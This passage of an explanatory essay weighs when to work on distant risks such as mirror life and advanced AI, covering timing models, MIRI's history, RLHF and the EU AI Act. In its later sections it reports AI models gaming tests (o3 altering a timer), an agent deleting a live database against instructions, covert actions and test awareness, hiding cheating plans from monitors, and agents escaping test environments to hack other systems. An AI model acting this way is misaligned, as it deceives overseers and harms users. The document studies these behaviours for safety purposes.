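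Almost everyone opposes making a mirror organism, but scientists still disagree about which research to prohibit. Research on mirror molecules and on building ordinary cells from scratch has good uses, but progress in both would make a mirror cell easier to build. At the Geneva meeting Gérard Escher, an adviser to GESDA, argued for a few clear, narrow prohibitions over a broad framework meant to cover every danger. The history of the 14-day limit supports his argument for clarity, but it also suggests that the main difficulty will come later, when a prohibited step has become useful to someone.

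### What success would look like

Success would mean that nobody ever creates a mirror organism and that scientists can still develop drugs from mirror molecules. It will be hard to credit either outcome to the warning. *Biological risk from the mirror world* describes the field as small and thinly funded, and puts mirror life decades away at the pace of research at the time, unless something such as AI sped up biology. So nobody would have made a mirror bacterium for many years even if the 38 scientists had published nothing.

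Suppose, for illustration, that the warning cut the chance of someone creating mirror life by 2045 from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. That would be a very large benefit. But the chance of reaching 2045 without mirror life would have risen only from 95 to 99 per cent, so its absence would be almost no evidence about whether the warning had helped. Mirror life could also be absent because it was too hard to build.

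Intermediate steps are more informative. The few scientists who gave up their own plans are direct evidence that the warning or the discussions behind it changed practice. Stronger evidence would be a funder rejecting an actual proposal, a law that covered private laboratories, or a company declining to make a complete mirror genome that a customer was ready to pay for. A fall in research on mirror drugs would be evidence of the kind of harm Nordmann feared.

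The danger is also hard to confirm, because the only complete test would be to build the organism. But researchers can test parts of the argument safely, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports that scientists may now have a way to recognise mirror life. If the fear proves exaggerated, the ban will have done little harm, since the signatories saw few benefits that only a living mirror bacterium could provide.

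## Estimates of when to work on a distant risk, 2014 to 2026

The scientists who warned about mirror life in 2024 thought it was at least ten years away. When Toby Ord, the philosopher who described "nearsightedness", asked in 2014 what people worried about advanced AI should do first, he expected the technology to be more than ten years away. He and others have since tried to estimate how much the timing of such work matters. Their figures are mostly guesses, but their models show which assumptions favour waiting and how strong those assumptions must be.

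### Ord's reasons for waiting and for starting

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord 2014) is about risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Ord imagined a researcher who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that AI was not the main danger, that she had studied the wrong part of the problem, that a policy would have done more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. In any of these cases, she could have achieved more by waiting until she could see the problem clearly. Other things being equal, this nearsightedness makes an hour of work more valuable the later it comes.

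Ord set four considerations against this:

- **Course setting:** if a movement is training the wrong kind of specialist, it wastes less when someone notices early.
- **Self-improvement:** people who gain skills or political influence early can use them for longer.
- **Growth:** an early hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later.
- **Serial depth:** some research has stages that must follow one another, like the storeys of a skyscraper, so adding people at the end cannot make up for lost years.

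He was least certain about serial depth. The examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most, which would not justify starting decades ahead.

Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. He thought work on growth, such as recruiting, or on course setting might produce ten times as much value. If he measured both against the same baseline, an hour of recruiting in 2014 could have been worth over a hundred times as much as an hour of specific research.

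These sizes depended on how much time was left before human-level AI. In a survey, 174 experts estimated when there would be a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI. The median answer was 2040, and among leading AI researchers it was 2050. Ord therefore assumed that people had 25 to 35 years. He suggested that careers devoted to the problem should shift over the decades from building a movement to accumulating money and influence, and then to specialist technical work.

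He allowed exceptions for early research that might be needed to find out whether the risk was credible, to interest mainstream academics, or to keep a movement going, since it is hard to recruit people to something that remains abstract. These exceptions cover much of what an early researcher would want to do, so his argument mainly counts against detailed solutions to problems that nobody yet understands well.

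### Cotton-Barratt's first model

Ord had reasoned from an expected date. His colleague Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, emphasised that nobody knew the date. Many people would have time to prepare for AI that arrived in 2070, but only those already working on the problem could prepare for AI that arrived in ten years. If AI came early, each of them would have contributed a larger share of the total effort.

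To turn this into a formula, he needed to know how quickly the value of extra work declines. Suppose, for illustration, that making AI safe might take anything from ten researcher-years to a million, and that each tenfold range in between is equally likely. There are five such ranges, so going from 10 to 100 researcher-years adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from 100 to 1,000 adds another 20 points but takes ten times as much extra work. The chance of success therefore rises with the logarithm of the total effort, x:

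chance of success = a + c ln x

The slope of this curve is c/x, so the value of one more unit of work is proportional to 1/x. When the total is ten times larger, an extra unit adds a tenth as much.

Cotton-Barratt then compared two problems. S is making AI safe if roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, and L is making it safe if such AI arrives 20 to 70 years away. For each problem X:

- p(X) is the probability that people will face it;
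- n(X) is how relevant an extra unit of work done now will be, allowing for nearsightedness;
- r(X) is the total relevant effort that everyone will put in before the solution is needed;
- v(X) is the value of one more unit of work.

The value of the extra unit is the chance that the problem arises, multiplied by how much the unit improves the chance of solving it. This makes v(X) proportional to p(X) × n(X)/r(X). Dividing the value for S by the value for L gives:

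v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked. Their median for the first fraction was 0.22, which makes later AI about four and a half times as likely as early AI. They thought present work was 1.5 times as relevant to early AI. They also expected the later problem to receive ten times as much effort in total. Putting these medians into the formula gives:

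0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

By this estimate, an extra unit of work on early AI was worth about three times as much as one on later AI, even though early AI was much less likely.

### The growth model

The first model assumes that work done now has no effect on how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that work attracts more work, and that the total grows exponentially until people need the solution.

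Suppose researchers have put 100 units of work into a problem. One more unit raises the total by 1 per cent, and if future growth is proportional to past work, the total stays 1 per cent higher from then on. With logarithmic returns, a 1 per cent increase adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the total has reached a thousand units or a million. The size of the future effort therefore stops mattering. What matters is h(X), the work people have already done, because a 1 per cent increase takes less work when that total is small:

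v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S) = 0.22 × 3 = 0.66

The 3 is the median estimate of how much more work people had already done on the later problem. On this model, work on later AI is worth about 1.5 times as much as work on early AI.

The models differ mainly in how future researchers affect the value of present work. In the first, future researchers dilute that value, and the later problem will have ten times as many researchers. In the second, present work brings in some of those future researchers. The simplified growth model also omits the nearsightedness term, which had favoured early AI. Cotton-Barratt thought both sets of assumptions were unrealistic and that the truth lay somewhere in between.

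### How far the estimates could move the answer

The researchers' guesses varied widely. The table below shows the results of changing one guess at a time while keeping the others at their medians. Results above 1 favour work on early AI.

| Estimate | Lowest and highest guess | First model | Growth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative likelihood, p(S)/p(L) | 0.17 to 1.7 | 2.6 to 26 | 0.51 to 5.1 |
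| Relevance of present work, n(S)/n(L) | 0.5 to 3 | 1.1 to 6.6 | Not used |
| Total effort, r(L)/r(S) | 1.4 to 30 | 0.46 to 9.9 | Not used |
| Past effort, h(L)/h(S) | 1 to 10 | Not used | 0.22 to 2.2 |

In the first model, only the guess about total effort can reverse the result by itself, which happens if the later problem will receive less than about three times as much work as the early one. Using all the lowest guesses gives 0.12 and using all the highest gives 153, although probably nobody held all the extreme views at once.

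The assumption of logarithmic returns matters just as much, as Cotton-Barratt acknowledged. If extra work never lost value, the effort term would disappear and the first model would give 0.22 × 1.5 = 0.33, in favour of later AI. If the value of extra work were inversely proportional to the square root of the total work done, the result would be 1.04, or almost even.

Cotton-Barratt concluded only that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, and that preparation for early AI might be getting too little attention. He also suspected a social reason for the neglect. Someone who prepares for an event with a 1 per cent chance will usually look foolish afterwards, even if preparing was sensible.

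His argument supports early work as insurance against a technology arriving sooner than expected. It gives much less support to direct work on a technology that people know is fifty years away, but people rarely know how far away a technology is. In 1984 leading biologists called the cloning of mammals by simple nuclear transfer impossible, and Dolly, the cloned sheep, was born twelve years later.

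### The dispute over whether it was too early

Others doubted that anyone could do useful safety research before advanced AI existed, and thought that people in the field would solve the problems as they appeared. In 2015 readers of the blogger Scott Alexander made this objection by suggesting that if Alan Turing had tried to prevent computer hacking in 1945, he might have recommended keeping punch cards in a locked box.

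Alexander replied that researchers could already study problems that would affect many possible designs. A system that learns from rewards might take control of its reward signal instead of doing its task. A system that follows formal decision rules might give in to an absurd threat because the stakes were enormous. One that takes instructions literally might do something its owner never wanted. He compared this research to learning relativity before building a very fast spaceship. But he was only about 50 per cent confident that useful research was possible yet, and equally unsure that people should start at once.

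He also gave three reasons not to leave the work to later researchers. A weak AI system may behave well only because it lacks the power to do anything else, so tests on it could mislead people about stronger ones. AI might go from human level to far beyond it in months. Finally, 25 years might not be long enough, since in 345 years philosophers had failed to resolve Pascal's Wager, a puzzle about tiny chances of infinite rewards.

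The first reason is the strongest because it challenges the assumption that waiting brings better information. The comparison with Pascal's Wager is weaker, because if philosophers have failed to resolve it for 345 years, starting 25 years early may not help much.

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued against waiting for a clear sign that advanced AI was near. He cited a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10 per cent of the time. A fire alarm gets people out because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Yudkowsky argued that AI would have no equivalent, since people could dispute the meaning of every sign.

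Yudkowsky added that experts often fail to see a breakthrough coming. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he helped to achieve it. Yudkowsky admitted that people also say "fifty years" when it is true, so the examples show only that such statements are poor evidence of how far away a technology is. He also argued that anyone who planned to start later should be able to say what work they would begin, and when. He thought most people who said "later" had no such schedule.

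Events have partly supported him. Experts still disagree by decades about when advanced AI will arrive. He also expected people to remain embarrassed to predict its arrival within ten years until almost the last moment, but in January 2025 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said publicly that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

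The case for leaving the work until later has also taken a new form. AI companies now plan to use AI systems to do much of the research on making later systems safe. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra discussed the plan's assumptions in an interview with Robert Wiblin, recorded in October 2025. According to the interview's introduction, none of the companies had committed a particular share of its AI labour to safety. In Cotton-Barratt's first model, a tenfold increase in later effort cuts the direct value of an hour's work now to a tenth, so the plan would be a strong reason to wait if people could rely on it. But the plan works only if AI becomes useful and trustworthy enough to help before it becomes dangerous.

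### A model of when to spend money

A funder faces a similar choice, since money invested now may pay for more work later. Cook and Corlouer modelled this choice for the Center on Long-Term Risk in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any intellectual task at least as well as people. They assumed that one funder controlled all the money set aside for AI risk by the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with its resources.

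Each year the funder spends some money on research and some on influence over AI development, and invests the rest. Returns diminish steeply. Doubling a year's research budget, for example, produces only 2^0.3, or 1.23, times as much new research. Research and influence together determine how well prepared the funder is. The chance of success then follows an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation helps little when preparation is very poor, a great deal in the middle, and little again when success is almost assured. A computer program looks for the spending schedule that maximises:

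U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt

Here p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t, and Q(t) is the chance that it goes well if it does. The discount rate d, set at 2 per cent a year, allows for other catastrophes that would make the preparation useless. The table shows roughly what share of its money the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030:

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
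|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Actual spending was at most 3 per cent a year, below every figure in the table. The effect of the S-shaped curve is clearest in the hard cases. If success is difficult and AGI is far off, the funder should save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve, but if AGI is close, there is no time to save.

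Cook and Corlouer also added a fire alarm, from which the funder learned when AGI was six months or a year away. This raised the model's measure of success by 36 or 56 per cent, partly because the funder could spend its reserves at the end. With an alarm, it was also best to spend faster beforehand, so in this model a funder who agrees with Yudkowsky that no alarm will come should spend somewhat more slowly than one who expects an alarm.

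The results warrant a lot of caution. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook said he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". They thought its greatest weakness was that it does not properly account for research the funder does not pay for, which is the research Alexander's critics expected to solve the problem.

The model also assumed that the movement's money would grow smoothly, at first by 20 per cent a year. More than half of the movement's estimated $32.3 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed the month after the study appeared. Starting with half as much money lowers the model's measure of success by about 31 per cent. The model also left out the risk of losing invested money, which is a reason to spend some of it sooner.

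### Forethought's estimates for 2027, 2035 and 2045

By 2026 many people working on AI risk were focusing on the possibility that AI would transform the world within a few years. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questioned whether this focus would do the most good. It is a rough note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The note compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For each date it estimates "leverage", the good that someone could do if that date were correct, regardless of how likely the date is.

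The value of preventing an AI takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future that people would then have. Earlier arguments had focused on the reduction in risk. The note estimated the value of that future by multiplying the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, giving power to people with good enough values, and avoiding later failures of reflection or cooperation. For 2027, the first author's figures were 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.21.

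| Date of full automation | First author | Second author |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The first author's factors for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, but this does not change the order. The two authors' estimates for 2027 differ almost fivefold, mainly because one put the chance of good enough values at 57 per cent and the other at 16 per cent. Both rated 2035 highest. They thought that an early date made extreme concentration of power in the United States more likely, and that a late one gave authoritarian governments, especially China's, more influence.

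By these figures, someone should focus on 2027 rather than 2035 only if they could reduce the risk of takeover by 29 to 54 per cent more in the 2027 case. This does not account for how likely each date is. The authors thought that experienced researchers and policymakers who could start immediately might well meet this test, but that funders probably would not, because new organisations need time before they can use large sums. For work on improving the future after humanity has avoided a takeover, the authors tentatively favoured the longest timelines, in which survival seemed more likely.

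Their conclusion about different kinds of work is more useful than their numbers. They called several of the inputs "illegible guesses" and said that on another day they could easily have rated the future most valuable under the short timelines.

### What has changed since 2014

The number of years now looks like the weakest assumption. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all the forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means, roughly, AI so good at research that a company would choose it over the best human team working without AI. The forecasters had changed their forecasts after the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. If they are right, people in 2014 had about 13 years rather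 than 25 to 35.

Other forecasts are later. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) describes a panel of experts and skilled forecasters whose median date for AGI was 2050. The panel used a strict definition: AI had to outperform the top tenth of experts at 90 per cent of non-physical work and cost no more than five times as much. It answered in April and May 2026, before METR's estimate. There is also reason to discount forecasts of slow progress, since *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that nearly everyone had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress, and that forecasters with the best records in geopolitics had underestimated it most.

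Ord's date has hardly changed since 2014, when he used a survey that gave 2040. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), he gave a median of 2038 for AI that was doubling the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if misaligned, though the survey used a different definition. The time remaining has halved mainly because twelve years have passed. But he thinks there is a one-in-five chance that such AI will come within five years, and his 80 per cent range runs from 3 years to 100.

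This affects his earlier advice to emphasise course setting, self-improvement and growth for a decade, then specific research. That plan left fourteen years for the research if the decisive date is 2038, but three if it is 2027, in which case serial depth was more important than he supposed.

Cotton-Barratt's calculation, whose early period ran to 2035, also needs updating. Someone who now thinks AI is as likely to arrive before 2035 as in the fifty years after would replace his ratio of the two probabilities, 0.22, with 1. With the other medians unchanged, the first model then gives 15 and the growth model 3, so both favour preparing for early AI. But the other medians are out of date too. If people have by now done more work on early AI than on later AI, the term for past effort falls below 1, and the growth model again favours preparing for later AI, even with equal odds. Ord believes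 that people already working on AI risk hedge strongly against an early arrival, perhaps too strongly, while governments hedge too little.

Ord also thinks that people give up on slow projects too readily. In Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he estimated that a five-year project might lose 20 to 50 per cent of its expected value because AI could arrive first. To make up for that, it would need to be 1.25 to 2 times as good as a quick alternative, a modest requirement for founding an organisation or a research field. But for someone who is 80 per cent sure that AI will make the project useless before it is finished, the project would need to be five times as good.

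Ord considers changing moral norms among AI researchers an underrated approach. He says that scientists do not clone people or engineer genetically superior children, and that this is because people stopped wanting to. The history of both technologies supports him only in part. The scientist He Jiankui edited embryos, and companies now want to do the same. Low success rates, legal bans and weak demand also discouraged human cloning. A norm against a profitable kind of AI research would have to withstand much stronger commercial pressure.

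## AI safety and AI policy work done before capable models, 2000 to 2026

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky soon decided that this assumption was wrong. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, by the institute's chief executive, the organisation shifted its focus to alignment around 2003. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend.

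AI did not become feasible on a single date. A convenient marker is 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could write fluent text and attempt many tasks after seeing a few examples. ChatGPT followed in November 2022. MIRI's first work on alignment came about 17 years before GPT-3. MIRI worried most about systems that outthink people in every field. Those systems do not exist yet, so nobody can fully judge the early work.

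### The mathematics of idealised agents

MIRI began full-time technical research in 2013. Soares and Fallenstein set out its programme in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014). Nobody could experiment on superhuman AI, so they proposed using simplified mathematical agents to study problems that almost any such system would face.

MIRI hoped to do for aligned AI what Claude Shannon had done for computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described how a machine with unlimited time could play perfectly by searching the tree of possible moves. That procedure is far too slow to run, but it gave programmers the concepts they needed to write practical programs.

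One problem in early AI safety work was how to design an agent that lets people switch it off. If an agent gets 10 points for finishing a task and none for being shut down, it has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the off button. If it gets 12 points for being shut down, it has a reason to press the button itself. Making the two scores equal removes both incentives, but the agent has no reason to keep the button working. Soares and Fallenstein considered this kind of method only a partial solution.

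Another problem concerned an AI that designs a smarter successor. The AI cannot predict everything the successor will do, so it has to trust the successor's reasoning in general. But Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent logical system strong enough for basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so an AI that accepts only what it can prove cannot fully trust even a copy of itself.

Soares and Fallenstein admitted that work begun so early might prove irrelevant. A reader commenting on *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed, and thought safety and capability "must co-evolve".

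In 2016 the American funder Open Philanthropy reviewed five of MIRI's recent results, with help from four technical advisers and eight outside academics. It judged the total output comparable to what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning did produce today's capable systems, so the advisers had identified the work's main weakness. The four advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei) were not neutral, since they also co-wrote that year's main alternative to MIRI's programme. But Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, was the most favourable to MIRI.

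Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, partly to recognise its early work in explaining the alignment problem. This was less than the $1.5 million a year Open Philanthropy had considered. A year later it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years.

Chatbot developers have used almost none of the mathematics from this early work. Some of the concepts lasted, especially corrigibility, MIRI's term for an AI's willingness to let people correct it. In the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, the company asks them not to undermine appropriate human oversight. But the constitution is written in ordinary English, and although the company uses it in training, no theorem guarantees that a model will comply.

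### MIRI's turn from research to policy

MIRI changed its plans several times. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced that the institute would spend about half of its research time on a new programme on machine learning. From 2017 to 2020 MIRI concentrated on a third, engineering-heavy programme, which its leaders then said had "largely failed". In 2023 it made policy and public communication its priorities, and in June 2024 it parted with the team working on idealised agents. MIRI (2024) explained that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares no longer expected such work to yield significant results in time.

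The institute gave two reasons for the change. It had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment before smarter-than-human AI arrived, and ChatGPT had made politicians and the public much more willing to listen. In late 2023, its researchers' median forecast was that artificial general intelligence would arrive in nine years. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* states the new aim of persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

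MIRI's experience could mean that its theory needed decades of successive steps, as Ord's point about serial depth would suggest, or that it was the wrong theory for the systems people went on to build. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, defended the choice to work on theory in *Big Picture AI Safety*, a summary of interviews with 17 experts in 2023 and early 2024. He said theory was the best anyone could do because there had been no highly capable general models to experiment on. That is a fair defence of those who chose the work, but it also supports the sceptic's argument that early researchers lack the tools they need.

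### The 2016 list of concrete problems

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, avoided superintelligence on purpose. They thought that extreme scenarios led to imprecise speculation, and instead described accidents that could happen with ordinary machine learning. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is quicker than going round it.
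- **Reward hacking:** it earns its reward for seeing no mess by covering its camera.
- **Scalable oversight:** it must learn which objects to throw away, but its owners are too busy to answer every question.
- **Safe exploration:** it experiments with a wet mop near an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** it applies habits from the office in a factory, where they are dangerous.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) predicted that reward hacking would become more common as AI systems and their environments grew more complex, and suggested ten possible remedies. One was to cap the reward, although a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess could still earn the full capped amount by covering its camera. Another was to plant "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that a well-behaved system would leave alone, and to stop any system that exploited them.

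*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several AI safety problems into small computer games. The two learning algorithms it tested were good at maximising the visible reward, but failed where that reward left out something the designers wanted. The paper describes this failure as expected, since neither algorithm had any means of dealing with such problems.

### Learning from human preferences

For many tasks, people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write down a formula for it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had an AI system learn the formula from human judgements, in three steps that ran at the same time:

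1. The system acted in a video game or a simulated robot's body, trying to maximise a predicted reward.
2. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict those choices and supplied the reward for the first step.

If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards in two clips, the model's probability that a person will prefer the first is:

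P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If two options have equal total predicted rewards, each has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88 per cent. Training adjusts the predicted rewards until these probabilities match people's actual choices as closely as possible. With about an hour of human time, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Their solution to one problem on the 2016 list was itself open to reward hacking. They had to keep collecting judgements during training, partly to stop the system from exploiting mistakes in the reward model.

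OpenAI used the method to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that this took less than 2 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and made the model more helpful to users than making it 100 times larger would have. About 40 contractors supplied the judgements. ChatGPT used the same method, by then known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became a standard part of training chatbots.

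This is the best-documented case of early AI safety work entering general use. The 2017 paper cites the 2016 list and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) as sources of the concern behind it. Christiano and Amodei worked on both the list and the method, and Christiano later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which proposed extending the approach, cites problem definitions from MIRI and the 2016 list as work it builds on.

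Christiano and colleagues cite a long line of earlier research on learning from human ratings, and say their algorithm follows the same basic approach as papers from 2012 and 2014. Their main contribution was to make this approach work with large neural networks. Companies also had a strong commercial reason to make models follow instructions, so without their paper somebody else would probably have taken this step within a few years.

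### Which predicted problems appeared

Reward hacking is now common. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of research engineering tasks. When asked to make a program run faster, for example, it altered the timer. On a larger set of mostly software tasks, it cheated in only 8 of 1,087 attempts. METR thought this was partly because models could see the scoring code in the first set.

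Side effects have appeared too. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database, despite instructions to change nothing.

The evidence on deception is closer to MIRI's predictions. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, put o3 in situations designed to elicit covert actions, such as hiding relevant information. The model took such actions in 13 per cent of cases. After training to reduce this behaviour, the figure fell to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model showed more awareness that it was being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

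Soares and Fallenstein had warned that an agent penalised for deception would look for behaviour that the penalty's definition did not cover. OpenAI researchers found something similar in March 2025. When they penalised a model for writing in its reasoning that it planned to cheat, it often kept cheating and stopped mentioning the plan.

These results show that MIRI foresaw some of the ways AI would misbehave, so a commenter on its communications strategy was too harsh in complaining that it had made no major validated predictions in twenty years. But MIRI largely misjudged how people would build AI. As another commenter fairly observed, Yudkowsky had dismissed neural networks and played down the importance of computing power.

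| Strand | Lead time to GPT-3 | Did the problem appear? | What later practice used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealised agents (2014) | 6 years | Deception did, in tests | Concepts, but little mathematics |
| *Concrete Problems* (2016) | 4 years | Yes, especially reward hacking | The problem list and the idea of testing for each problem |
| Human preferences (2017) | 3 years | Yes, goals were hard to write down | The method itself |

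The most used strands were the latest and the closest to existing technology, as a sceptic would expect. But three strands are a small sample, and the two later ones drew on arguments that MIRI and Bostrom had popularised. The work has also been better at identifying problems than at solving them. RLHF made chatbots useful without eliminating reward hacking, and no leading developer is known to train chatbots with the impact penalties proposed in 2016.

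### How early writing and funding reached the laboratories

Early AI safety work probably had its largest effect through the people it influenced and brought together. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind (now part of Google) in 2010, has said that concern about safety was a large part of his motivation. He and his co-founder Demis Hassabis met Peter Thiel, an important early investor, through the Singularity Summit, a conference that MIRI co-hosted.

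Elon Musk read *Superintelligence* in 2014 and the next year gave $10 million for AI safety research through the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. Amodei sat on the panel that reviewed the grant applications, according to Open Philanthropy. Late in 2015 Musk helped found OpenAI, which cited safety as a main reason for its existence. Sam Altman, another founder, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI and had helped DeepMind get funding. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million.

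Amodei and Olah joined OpenAI. OpenAI announced Amodei's departure in December 2020, and in 2021 he, Olah and several other former colleagues founded Anthropic because they wanted more emphasis on safety. Jaan Tallinn, an investor who had become interested in AI risk through Yudkowsky's writing, led Anthropic's first large funding round. Christiano helped design the first company safety frameworks and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

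Ord had recommended recruiting early, among other things, and the early work succeeded at this. But safety researchers inside companies did not always get what they needed. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to solve alignment within four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

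### The objection that safety work sped up the race

Of the 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, five thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad. Daniel Filan said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect something had gone wrong. Another interviewee, Jamie Bernardi, thought OpenAI might have done good overall, because ChatGPT drew the policy world's attention to AI. The sample was small, included nobody from MIRI and was not meant to be representative.

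A narrower version of the objection concerns RLHF. Hendrycks and Mazeika pointed out in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) that users prefer smarter models, so training a model on users' preferences can make it more capable as well as safer. They wanted safety researchers to measure both effects and favour methods that improved safety without adding much capability. But they also argued for starting early, citing an estimate that about 75 per cent of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development.

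In a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano defended his own part in that research. One commenter guessed that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment. Another answered that people would soon have noticed what language models could do anyway. If the $10 billion was 2 to 5 per cent of relevant investment, it might have brought advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. Christiano also thought that training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well as RLHF. The AI safety company Conjecture replied in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* that it is dangerous to excuse capabilities work by saying that others would soon do something similar. It thought the harm from such work was much larger than it appeared.

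These are guesses about one method or one product. The safety movement probably had more effect by founding whole companies. Google already had a large AI laboratory, and its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, so capable chatbots would have arrived without the movement. But OpenAI was quicker to bet on very large models, and competition between it, Google and Anthropic has been intense. My guess is that the movement brought capable AI forward by months or a few years. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how much safer safety-minded founders make a dangerous technology, and on how much the lost time was needed.

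### The European Union's AI Act

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the first broad law on AI. The draft sorted systems by intended use. It banned a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring, and set strict conditions for others, such as hiring. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which have no single intended use, even though GPT-3 was almost a year old.

The change of course often credited to ChatGPT began before its release. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute urged the EU to cover general-purpose systems, and that November the member states' negotiators drafted an article on them but exempted most of them. By December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release, the governments had agreed on a position that would apply some requirements to general-purpose systems, with the details to follow.

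The release of ChatGPT turned this modest provision into one of the main disputes over the law. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for specific duties on the developers of such models. In November France, Germany and Italy, worried about their own AI companies, asked for self-regulation instead. Negotiators reached a compromise the next month that requires all developers of general-purpose models to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Officials can check this number, as they can the 14-day limit on embryo research, but it is only a rough guide to danger.

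These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. According to The Next Web, the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think an exemption for research covers such tests.

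The early draft of the EU AI Act did not cover general-purpose AI models, which turned out to be the most important technology. But it meant a bill was already before Parliament when ChatGPT appeared, which helped the Union agree on rules about a year later. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee had similarly helped by already being in place when gene therapy arrived. The Future of Life Institute, part of the AI safety movement, is documented as having pressed for rules on general-purpose models, though legislators would very probably have added some after ChatGPT without that pressure.

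### Company safety frameworks

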